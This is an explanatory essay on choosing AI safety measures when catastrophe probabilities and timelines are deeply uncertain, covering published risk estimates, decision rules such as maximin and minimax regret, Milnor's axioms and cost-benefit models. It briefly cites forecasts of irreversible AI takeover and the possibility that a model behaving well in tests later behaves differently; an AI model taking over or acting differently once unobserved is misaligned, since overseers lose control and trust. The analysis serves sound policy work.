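# How to choose AI safety measures when long-term risks and costs are deeply uncertain

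## What has to be decided, and why is the uncertainty called deep?

An AI safety measure is anything a government or developer pays for, or gives up, to make harm from artificial intelligence less likely or less severe. Some measures cost a few million dollars a year, and some would idle a large part of an industry. Somebody has to pay for them now, but the harm they guard against may come in two years, in fifty, or never. The people who know the technology best disagree about how large the danger is and what would reduce it. Planners of dams, coastlines and water supplies have worked on similar problems for decades and call this work decision making under deep uncertainty. Economists have weighed costs against benefits that may not arrive for even longer.

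Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models now in use and their immediate successors. A small number of companies build these models, and their main input is compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes three ways a company can use its compute: running models for paying customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Safety research covers getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, understanding what goes on inside it, and testing it. Chips used for safety research earn no revenue in the meantime, so even a measure that appears in no budget has a cost.

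### The measures and what they cost

Research funding produces knowledge about today's models that may also protect people from later and stronger ones. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger safety research averts for each dollar spent. Testing rules require developers to check their models for dangerous abilities, and somebody must employ the people who do the checking. The think tank IFP wants the US Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year.

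Limits on compute restrict how much developers may use to build stronger models. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. A pause goes further and stops work on stronger models for a time. Its budget cost is close to nothing, but the developer loses sales, the public waits longer for the next model's benefits, and a foreign rival may catch up.

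Preparation for accidents assumes that the other measures will sometimes fail. It includes incident reporting and agreed plans for who does what in an emergency. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that developers' current policies concentrate on prevention and neglect preparation. Mengesha's explanation is that everyone benefits from preparation, while the costs fall on the few who must slow down or keep standby capacity. A company that weighs only its own costs and benefits can therefore reject a measure whose benefits to society exceed its costs. Mengesha still thinks prevention deserves the larger share of spending where human survival is at stake, and argues only that the next dollar may do more good if spent on preparation.

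The natural way to compare such different things is by total cost, which is what a safety measure costs now plus the later costs and losses that remain under it. The $84 million a year for testing comes to $168 million over two years and $1.68 billion over twenty, before any adjustment for prices or for the lower weight people give to distant payments. The total also includes the harm from problems the testers miss, which could be far larger than either figure. Doing nothing has a total cost too, made up entirely of losses.

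The losses depend on the hazard, which is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan shows how to convert a hazard into a probability. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because an irreversible catastrophe can happen only once. The same formula also converts a published probability back into a hazard.

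### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

A casino faces risk in the strict sense, because it knows the probability of every number on the roulette wheel and can calculate its average takings. A car insurer is in nearly as good a position, because it can estimate the odds of a claim from the records of millions of similar drivers. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight proposed keeping the word "risk" for cases like these and using "uncertainty" where the odds can't be calculated or estimated from similar cases. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty. In the textbook version, the decision-maker can list everything that might happen and knows what each action would lead to, but doesn't know the probabilities.

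The usual definition of deep uncertainty goes back to *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND Corporation book on long-term policy. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* (Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot, 2016) restates it to say that uncertainty is deep when decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works and where its boundaries lie, which results matter and by how much, or how probable the various values of the uncertain inputs are. Even if every expert is quite sure, the uncertainty is deep if they disagree and nothing will settle the disagreement before the decision is due. Lempert and colleagues respond by asking which actions today would be consistent with long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

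*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) describes four levels of uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance. At level 1, the future is clear enough for a single forecast. At level 2, there are several possible futures with a probability for each, and at level 3, a few plausible futures without probabilities. Level 4 is deep uncertainty, where there are a great many plausible futures or we know only that something crucial is unknown. For an AI testing agency, next year's rent is level 1, staff turnover is level 2, and which of a few rival bills will set its powers is level 3. Whether a model that behaves well in tests will still do so once it helps to design its successors is level 4.

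People also disagree about which level of uncertainty a problem belongs to. *Levels of Uncertainty* (2021), a blog summary that draws on work by Walker, Marchau and Swanson, recommends using the deepest level anyone proposes until evidence persuades its proponents to accept a shallower one. This gives whoever trusts the available knowledge least something like a veto. For AI the rule is hardly needed, since the disagreement covers every part of the definition.

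The best evidence on how the system works comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). It asked about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median was the same in 2016 and 2022, so the typical researcher was still undecided after seven years of remarkable progress.

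Researchers also disagree about what would count as a good outcome of policy. When asked which pace of progress over five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35 percent chose a pace slower than the current one and 38 percent chose a faster one. Several safety measures slow progress, and researchers are split on whether that is a drawback or a benefit.

The probabilities are even more uncertain. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyzes 1,321 answers from the same survey on the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Multiplying the loss by the mean instead of the median therefore makes the expected loss about three times as large.

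### What the catastrophe estimates measure

Individual estimates vary even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from well-known people in the field, ranging from under 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy), but notes that they do not all mean the same thing by "doom". The same problem affects the group estimates that appear most often in policy debates, which come from the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios of AI development; Samotsvety (2022), a team of forecasters with strong track records; and Grace and colleagues, who put three differently worded questions to separate groups of researchers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds a figure from the public forecasting site Metaculus, as of March 2026.

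| Source | Estimate | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 75% | Irreversible AI takeover | A full-speed takeoff lasting 1.5 years |
| Samotsvety | 25% | Takeover by AI with goals its makers did not intend | By 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe |
| Grace and colleagues | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | No date |
| Grace and colleagues | Median 10%, mean 19.4% | The same, through human inability to control advanced AI | No date |
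| Grace and colleagues | Median 5%, mean 14.4% | The same, from AI advances | Within 100 years |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, from Metaculus | About 3% | Extinction or near-extinction through AI | By 2100 |

The 75 percent figure applies only if developers go through "takeoff" at full speed. Takeoff here means the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. The AI Futures Project offered the figure "for the sake of example", just after saying it was highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty of the problem, so quoting the figure as the group's forecast for the world would be a mistake.

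The top two rows differ greatly when converted into monthly hazards. A 75 percent chance over 18 months is an average hazard of about 7.7 percent a month. Samotsvety's 25 percent, spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, is about 0.03 percent a month, roughly 250 times lower. If the danger were spread evenly, which Samotsvety's forecasters surely do not believe, a measure that worked perfectly for two years and then lapsed would remove about a fortieth of it. In the 75 percent case, the same measure would cover the whole dangerous period.

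The eleven forecasters behind the 25 percent figure also disagreed widely. Their answers ranged from 3 to 91.5 percent, and the group dropped the highest and lowest before averaging. Before joining the group, five of the forecasters had not been deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement long concerned about AI catastrophe. Those five gave an average of 14 percent.

In the survey rows, researchers gave a higher median probability to extinction through loss of control than to extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. No single researcher contradicted themselves, because each saw only one of the questions, but the answers seem to depend on the wording at least as much as on any settled belief about the world.

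### Whether such numbers are worth anything

In a November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental doom object to "seemingly precise" claims of this sort about catastrophic risk. They want analysts to examine how harm would actually come about, and they expect most of the dangers to resemble old ones.

Grace and colleagues themselves give some of the best reasons to doubt their survey's forecasts. They say that experts in a subject often forecast it poorly, and that only 15 percent of the researchers they contacted took part. They also cite a related study in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how the researchers asked the question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts have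 had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas worry least. This may be because unfamiliarity makes people worry less, or because people who already worry are more likely to read about safety. Even if estimates agreed, that would not be much evidence that they were right. When Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models, their answers clustered tightly around 10 percent, which Kauk explains by saying that they probably repeat what humans have published.

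Grace and colleagues reply that "educated guesses are what we must all rely on", and that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make them. That is a little weak on its own. A stronger reply is that nobody can avoid assuming a probability, because the decision implies one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a measure costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of a $20 trillion loss by a tenth. On average, it pays for itself if the chance without it is above 0.5 percent. An official who rejects the measure because the probability is unknowable makes the same choice as one who puts the probability below 0.5 percent. Every group estimate in the table is above that threshold, though LeCun's estimate is below it.

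So a rough range is sometimes enough to decide on, and sometimes the choice depends on whom one believes. The critics still have a good point, because the assumption that a measure cuts the danger by a tenth was also invented. Whether it cuts the danger by that much or not at all depends on how the harm would happen, which the Breakthrough paper calls for people to study.

### Two years or several decades

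Timing is as contested as size. In the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (10 November 2026) think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The biggest influence on their forecast was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the developer Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI helps with the work.

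On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They too expect capabilities to improve quickly, and they call the technology transformative, but they expect the speed of human and organizational change to determine how fast society is transformed. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also doubt the model behind most forecasts of self-accelerating research. They argue that AI does very well where success is easy to verify and much less well on open-ended work, and expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote in their first tests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that took decades to spread through the economy.

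The forecasts themselves can change substantially within months. In August 2026, the chance of the acceleration that the AI Futures Project inferred from METR's report in November was less than 4 percent under even the most aggressive version of the project's model. Earlier in the year, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Grace and colleagues found larger shifts among researchers more broadly, whose expected date for human-level performance moved 13 to 48 years closer, depending on the wording, between surveys fourteen months apart. A measure justified only by this quarter's forecast may lose that justification within its first budget year.

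A programme that takes five years to train safety researchers delivers nothing in time if the critical period is 2027, but it may be the best measure on the list if the critical period is the 2040s. Roughly the opposite is true of a one-year pause that starts in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He considers a plan bad if it assumes there is more time than that, or if it assumes 2027 and has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

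## Which rules can choose a measure without agreed probabilities?

Mowshowitz wants a plan to hold up whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. We can apply this test by working out how the plan would do in each case, without knowing how likely either date is. Statisticians and economists have proposed more exact rules of this kind since the 1940s. A small table is enough to try them out, with a row for each measure and a column for each future (a complete set of assumptions about how the world turns out).

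All the numbers in the table below are invented and could be in billions of dollars. The danger from AI may turn out to be low, medium or high, and the decision-maker can choose one of three measures. "Minimal measures" cost nothing now and leave society exposed. A "standing programme" of testing and research costs 6 now and prevents much of the later harm. A "heavy restriction" on AI development costs 25 now and prevents nearly all of it. Each cell adds the cost now to the full later cost, without the discount that economists usually apply to distant payments.

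| Measure | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal measures | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 30 = 30 | 0 + 100 = 100 |
| Standing programme | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 34 = 40 |
| Heavy restriction | 25 + 0 = 25 | 25 + 0 = 25 | 25 + 5 = 30 |

Each measure is the cheapest in one of the three futures, so the choice depends on how much each column should count.

### What each rule recommends

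When people agree on the probabilities, they usually compare measures by expected cost, which is the average of a measure's totals weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a worried expert gives low, medium and high danger probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected cost of minimal measures is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 100 = 19. The same calculation gives 11.2 for the programme and 25.5 for the restriction, so the worried expert should choose the programme. A relaxed expert, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, gets 4.4, 7.2 and 25.1 and should choose minimal measures. The two experts choose differently even though their probabilities are far closer together than those of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey.

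The worst-case rule, or maximin, needs no probabilities. It picks the row whose largest total is smallest. The largest totals are 100 for minimal measures, 40 for the programme and 30 for the restriction, so the rule picks the restriction. Sinn (1980), in *The Principle of Insufficient Reason*, credits the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald and a rival, minimax regret, to Niehans and Savage.

Regret is how much worse a measure does in a given future than the best measure for that future. If the danger turns out high, the best measure is the restriction, at 30. Minimal measures cost 100 in that future, so their regret there is 70. Working through the other cells in the same way gives this:

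| Measure | Regret, low danger | Regret, medium danger | Regret, high danger | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal measures | 0 | 18 | 70 | 70 |
| Standing programme | 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Heavy restriction | 25 | 13 | 0 | 25 |

Minimax regret chooses the measure whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the programme. The restriction does badly under this rule because it wastes 25 if the danger turns out to be low, a case that the worst-case rule leaves out.

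The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in a series of notes in 1951, which *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) discusses. The decision-maker gives the worst case a weight w between 0 and 1, gives the best case the remaining 1 − w, and chooses the measure with the lowest score. Minimal measures score 100w, the programme 6 + 34w and the restriction 25 + 5w. Minimal measures therefore score lowest when w is below about 0.09, the programme when w is between about 0.09 and 0.66, and the restriction when w is higher. Officials with fairly different degrees of pessimism would choose the programme, but the rule doesn't specify how pessimistic an official should be.

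Satisficing means choosing an option that meets a set standard. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defends a version that picks the option that meets the standard under the widest set of circumstances. The result depends largely on where the standard is set. If the total must be no more than 20, the programme meets the standard in two futures, minimal measures in one and the restriction in none. If the limit is 35, only the restriction meets it in all three.

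Another rule treats the three futures as equally likely because nobody has a reason to favour any of them. The averages are then 43.3, 19.3 and 26.7, and the programme ranks first again.

The programme does well under most of these rules because of the invented figures, above all the 34 for the later harm that remains under the programme when the danger is high. Minimax regret would switch to the restriction if that figure were above 49, and even the worst-case rule would choose the programme if it were below 24. Nobody has measured the real counterpart of that figure, as Gan points out, and no rule for handling unknown probabilities can make up for the missing measurement.

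### Ellsberg's urns and ranges of probability

The worst-case rule, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule ignore probabilities, so their answers wouldn't change even if everyone agreed that high danger had a one-in-a-million chance. This wastes information, because people who can't settle on a probability usually still know something about it. Much of the later work on these rules has been about how to use that knowledge.

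The statistician Leonard Savage held that a rational person's choices always fit some set of probabilities, whether or not the person has any in mind. Daniel Ellsberg doubted this and devised choices to test it. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes one with two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds only black and red balls, but the player doesn't know how many of each. A player who bets on a colour and draws it wins $100. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on urn A.

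No probabilities fit those choices. Someone who prefers black from urn A to black from urn B must think urn B gives black less than half the time. The same person also prefers red from urn A, so must think urn B gives red less than half the time. But every ball in urn B is black or red, so the two chances must add up to 1. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, thought many reasonable people had no wish to obey Savage's axioms in such cases, and called their behaviour "deliberate and orderly".

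Another of Ellsberg's examples shows more exactly what goes wrong. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, start from a version in which event A has a chance of one in three, and events B and C share the other two-thirds in unknown proportions. A player may well prefer a bet that pays 10 if A happens to one that pays 10 if B happens. If both bets are changed to also pay 10 if C happens, Savage's axioms require the player's preference to stay the same, because both bets have gained the same thing. Yet many players switch to the second bet. It now pays if B or C happens, which has a chance of exactly two-thirds. The first bet now pays if A or C happens, and the chance of that could be anything from one-third to 1.

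Gilboa and Schmeidler turned this caution into a rule. A person who can't settle on one set of probabilities keeps a whole collection of them, C, and judges each option by its lowest expected value anywhere in the collection:

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Here f is the option, u measures how good each outcome is, and E_P is the average under the probabilities P. Suppose a player thinks the chance of black in urn B could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. If u is the number of dollars won, a bet that pays $100 on black is worth $30 at worst, and so is the same bet on red. Either bet on urn A is worth $50, so the player prefers urn A, as in Ellsberg's pattern.

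They also proved that a person's choices fit this rule if and only if their preferences meet two main conditions and some fairly routine ones, such as consistency. The first, uncertainty aversion, means that someone who finds two options equally good must like a mixture of them at least as much. For example, a player who tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B has an even chance of winning whatever the urn holds, so the toss removes the uncertainty about the odds. The second, certainty independence, means that mixing both options with the same guaranteed outcome must not reverse the player's preference between them.

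When the rule is applied to costs, the decision-maker finds each measure's highest expected cost in the collection and picks the measure for which it is lowest. If the collection contains the worried expert's probabilities, the relaxed expert's and every mixture of the two, the highest expected cost always lies at one end of the range. For all three measures, it lies at the worried expert's end. The highest expected costs are 19, 11.2 and 25.5, so the decision-maker picks the programme. The rule is the same as minimizing expected cost when the collection contains only one set of probabilities, and the same as the worst-case rule when it contains every possible set.

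The choice therefore depends heavily on which experts are included in the collection. If we add a third expert who puts 0.8 on high danger and 0.1 on each of the other futures, the highest expected costs become 83, 33.8 and 29, and the rule selects the restriction, however many relaxed experts are also included. A government that used this rule and included everyone with a published estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe would in practice be following its most alarmed adviser.

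*Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares this rule with a stricter one, which ranks one option above another only if it does at least as well under every set of probabilities in the collection. With the original two experts, the programme beats the restriction under both (11.2 against 25.5, and 7.2 against 25.1), so the stricter rule eliminates the restriction. The experts disagree on whether the programme beats minimal measures, so the rule doesn't rank those two. Many real disputes seem similar, in that the analysis can rule out an option but somebody still has to choose among the rest.

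The smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff and colleagues is less extreme, because it gives every expert some weight:

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])]

The model first uses each expert's probabilities, π, to calculate an expected value for the option. The function φ then transforms these values so that bad ones count for more than good ones if the person dislikes this kind of uncertainty. Finally, the model averages the transformed values, using μ to weight each expert.

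Suppose the decision-maker gives the relaxed expert a weight of 0.8 and the worried one 0.2. A plain average of their expected costs is 7.3 for minimal measures and 8.0 for the programme, which narrowly favours minimal measures. Squaring each expected cost before averaging is one simple way to make high costs count for more. Minimal measures then score 0.2 × 19² + 0.8 × 4.4², or about 88, while the programme wins with a lower score of about 66. The decision-maker accepts a slightly higher average cost in return for an expected cost that hardly depends on which expert is right.

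Klibanoff and colleagues see their model's main advantage as separating how uncertain people are from how much they mind uncertainty. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, a larger collection of probabilities could reflect either more uncertainty or a stronger aversion to it. Klibanoff and colleagues also show that this older rule is the extreme case of their model, in which aversion to uncertainty is infinite. The weights are the model's weak point, at least for AI policy. One of the paper's examples is a manager who consults several experts and has a prior belief about how credible each one is. A single manager may have such a belief, but legislators who can't agree on the chance of a catastrophe are unlikely to agree on how far to trust each person who estimates it.

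### When the worst case should decide

In the invented table, every measure has its highest total in the high-danger future, so the worst-case rule uses only that column. It selects the restriction because the restriction costs 30 there and the programme costs 40. Choosing the restriction over the programme therefore saves 10 if the danger is high, but costs an extra 19 if it is low and 13 if it is medium. The rule would give the same answer even if high danger were almost impossible. It has serious defenders, although it sounds absurd when described this way.

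Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes the best-known defence of the worst-case rule, by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Gardiner imagines two options. One brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing how likely each result is, most people would take the second. Building on John Rawls, who used the worst-case rule in a theory of justice, Gardiner thinks precaution is right when three conditions hold: the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and faces outcomes under the other options that are hard to accept. He adds that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise any imaginable disaster would qualify.

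Economists have long objected that only someone with infinite fear of risk would follow the worst-case rule. Sunstein, a law professor, rejects this objection because it assumes that the person has probabilities and ignores them. Some economists deny that anyone is ever without probabilities. Milton Friedman thought we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein agrees that people's choices imply probabilities, but points out that his two Labradors' choices do too, and nobody would base policy on the dogs' probabilities. This is a fair reply to the argument that rejecting a measure implies a probability, because the fact that a choice implies a probability doesn't give anyone a reason to believe it.

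Sunstein takes another objection more seriously. People hardly need a rule to tell them to avoid a catastrophe when doing so costs almost nothing, and when it costs a lot, Rawls's second condition fails. Gardiner thought climate change met the condition because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. Sunstein thinks people clearly do care about what they would lose, and says the same of AI, where removing every worst case would also remove extraordinary gains in health and wealth. Societies also face many dangers at once. A society that spends all it can to remove one catastrophe of unknown probability may have nothing left for the next, or for a less extreme but still terrible event that has a 90 percent chance of happening.

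Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by guarding against it. Both questions can have rough answers even when the probabilities are unknown. Sunstein thinks the worst-case rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the options' possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not itself cause very large losses.

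In the invented table, these conditions support the programme over minimal measures, since it costs at most 6 more in any future and cuts the worst total from 100 to 40. They don't support going from the programme to the restriction, which cuts the worst total only from 40 to 30. If the programme's high-danger cell represented human extinction, the case for the restriction would be far stronger, provided that the restriction prevented it. But the low-danger column might also need correcting, because a heavy restriction would cost far more than 25 if AI would have cured major diseases in that future. Sunstein warns regulators not to forget such "miracles" when they remove risks.

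Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, more bluntly calls the rule in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", but lists four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is so bad or so likely that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend removing it anyway. The other two are unknown probabilities and "fat tails", where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. The 2024 essay nevertheless concludes that strong protection is reasonable if nobody knows the probability of a genuine catastrophe and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and that taking too many precautions is then acceptable.

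Gardiner's own examples suggest how the realism test can fail. One was genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein thinks both arguments now look badly out of date. People who apply the test to AI today can't be sure they are judging any better.

Exact statements of precaution run into a logical problem too. Under one version, which the philosopher Martin Peterson examined in 2006, people should prefer the option less likely to end in catastrophe, and treat two options as equally good if the chances are the same. Two plans might each have a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, while one has a better chance of an excellent result the rest of the time. Almost anyone would prefer that plan, but under the principle the two are equally good. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that the conflict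 remains under deep uncertainty, even when people can't compare the likelihood of some events or the value of some outcomes. A defender could drop the part about ties, but Stewart has a similar result for a second version without it.

### How an unwanted option can change the choice

Minimax regret uses every column and gives a sensible answer in the invented table, but it has a weakness when the list of measures changes. Suppose somebody proposes a giant state laboratory that costs 60 now. If the danger turns out to be high, the rest of the world buys the laboratory's safety technology and it earns the 60 back. Otherwise it earns nothing. Its totals are therefore 60, 60 and 0.

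The best total in the high-danger future is now 0 instead of 30, so the regrets in that column go up. The largest regret is now 100 for minimal measures, 40 for the programme, 30 for the restriction and 60 for the laboratory. The rule therefore switches from the programme to the restriction, even though neither has changed and nobody is going to build the laboratory.

This can be defended, because the laboratory shows how much better people could have done in the high-danger future, and someone who cares about missed opportunities might want to know that. But it also means that a lobbyist for the restriction can win by proposing a scheme that no one wants. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) gives a condition that limits when this can happen. A new option can't change minimax regret's ranking of the others unless it is better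 than all of them in at least one future. Officials who use the rule can therefore ignore most additions to the list, but they should closely examine any new option that beats all the others in some future. In this case they would ask whether anyone believes the laboratory would earn its money back.

### What Milnor's axioms show

Each rule has an embarrassing case, and the search for a better rule runs into conflicting demands. In *Games Against Nature*, an early RAND study that became a book chapter in 1954, the mathematician John Milnor (1951) listed demands, or axioms, that a reasonable rule should meet and compared the classical rules against them. No rule can meet all of these demands, even though each sounds harmless.

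Three of these demands cause most of the difficulty. The first, which minimax regret fails, is that adding an option should not change the ranking of the others.

Another is that a cost nobody can avoid should not affect the choice. Suppose a recession unrelated to AI would add 20 to every total in the low-danger future, whichever measure is in place. The restriction's worst total rises from 30 to 45, while the programme's stays at 40, so the worst-case rule switches from the restriction to the programme, even though the recession has no bearing on which is better. Minimax regret passes this test because it subtracts one total from another, which cancels out the extra 20.

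The last of the three is that describing a future in more detail should not change the choice. The equal-probability rule fails this test. If an analyst splits high danger into four kinds of catastrophe, each with the same totals as before, there are six futures instead of three, and two-thirds of the weight falls on high danger. The programme's average rises to 29.7 and the restriction's to 28.3, so the rule switches to the restriction.

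Puppe and Schlag's version of Milnor's results shows that no rule can meet every demand. They start with demands that hardly anyone disputes, such as a consistent ranking and no dependence on the order of the columns, and add the one about splitting futures. Among the rules that meet these, only the worst-case rule is also unaffected by added options and by certain payments common to all options. Only minimax regret is unaffected by unavoidable costs of every kind and by added options that are never the outright best. A rule that met every demand would have to be both the worst-case rule and minimax regret, which is impossible because the two select different measures in the invented table.

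This proof works only if the possible outcomes in different futures overlap. That condition matters for AI, because many people would say that any outcome in a future where AI kills everyone is worse than any outcome in a future where it is harmless. Puppe and Schlag show that when the futures divide in this way, Milnor's axioms no longer single out the worst-case rule. A rule that ignores the bad futures and judges each measure only by its worst outcome in the good ones also satisfies them. So someone who wants the choice to depend on the catastrophic futures has to argue for that directly, because the axioms don't imply it.

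Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, has a newer proof that is short enough to follow in full. It adds a demand that the worst-case rule and Hurwicz's rule both fail, namely that a measure which is never costlier than another, and sometimes cheaper, must rank above it. A version of the heavy restriction that cost 30 in every future would tie with the original under the worst-case rule, though it is more expensive in two futures out of three. Here are three measures, with small invented costs and a high-danger future that the analyst has split in two:

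| Measure | Low danger | High danger, first kind | High danger, second kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Before the split, A cost 1 and 2, and B cost 2 and 1. These are the same numbers in reverse order, so without probabilities A and B tie. If splitting a future makes no difference, they still tie afterwards, and adding C to the list shouldn't change that. B and C also tie, because they differ only in that the 2 and one of the 1s have swapped places. If A ties with B and B ties with C, then A must tie with C. But C has to rank higher than A, because it costs less in the middle column and never costs more. These conclusions contradict each other, so at least one of the assumptions must be dropped. Gustafsson thinks it should be the assumption that splitting a future makes no difference.

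If that is right, sensitivity to splitting is no reason to reject the equal-probability rule in favour of another, because every plausible rule has the same problem. Sunstein would still call the rule arbitrary, since having no reason to think one future likelier than another is different from having a reason to think them equally likely. Gustafsson looks for a principled way to separate futures, and suggests counting two as different whenever some possible option would turn out differently in them, but admits this would probably multiply the number of futures enormously. A government choosing AI safety measures therefore also has to decide whether to list "AI catastrophe" once or in four varieties. It would be wise to settle the lists of futures and measures before anyone has worked out which measure they favour.

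## What does cost-benefit analysis say about spending on AI safety?

The rules that Milnor compared all start from a table that is already filled in. Filling in a real one means putting deaths and dollars on the same scale, which government agencies have done for decades when deciding on car safety, air pollution and similar issues. They use cost-benefit analysis, in which analysts add up a measure's costs and benefits in money and favour the measure if the benefits are larger. This requires probabilities, so the disagreements about AI still affect the result. But the analysis can show how likely a catastrophe would have to be, or how well a safety measure would have to work, for the spending to make sense.

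### The value of a statistical life

Analysts ask what people will pay to make their own death slightly less likely, not what a particular person's life is worth. In an example from the newsletter Platypus Economics, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life.

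Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from surveys and from people's behavior. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives as examples the prices people pay for bike helmets and smoke alarms, and the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Airbags cost Americans about $6 billion a year and prevent about 5,000 deaths, or $1.2 million per life saved, which is well below that range.

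### A model of safety spending

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), is the best-known application of cost-benefit analysis to AI. It values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. Gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States is about $85,000 per person per year, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's income. That amount is easier to accept given that the money protects perhaps forty more years of life and people can pay it gradually. Spread over ten to twenty years, it comes to roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

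Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, mostly by limiting their activities. He admits that nobody thinks 4 percent was the ideal amount.

The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and no one is offering that. To allow for spending that works only partly, the model has a typical person with income y, who spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period, ten years in the main version, AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(x), or turns out safe. The person chooses x to maximize

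u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, V is the value of the life that remains afterwards, and β marks down the future slightly. Future generations count for nothing. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs exactly as much satisfaction now as it adds in expected survival:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V

If s is the share of income that goes on safety, the same condition becomes

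s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Jones uses values that are meant to be low. He assumes that the risk is 1 percent, that raising spending by 1 percent reduces that risk by 0.01 percent, and that a life is worth 180 years of consumption. With these values, he gets recommended spending of 1.8 percent of GDP.

For fuller results the model needs a curve for how spending lowers risk:

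δ(x) = δ₀ [(1 − φ) + φ e^(−ax)]

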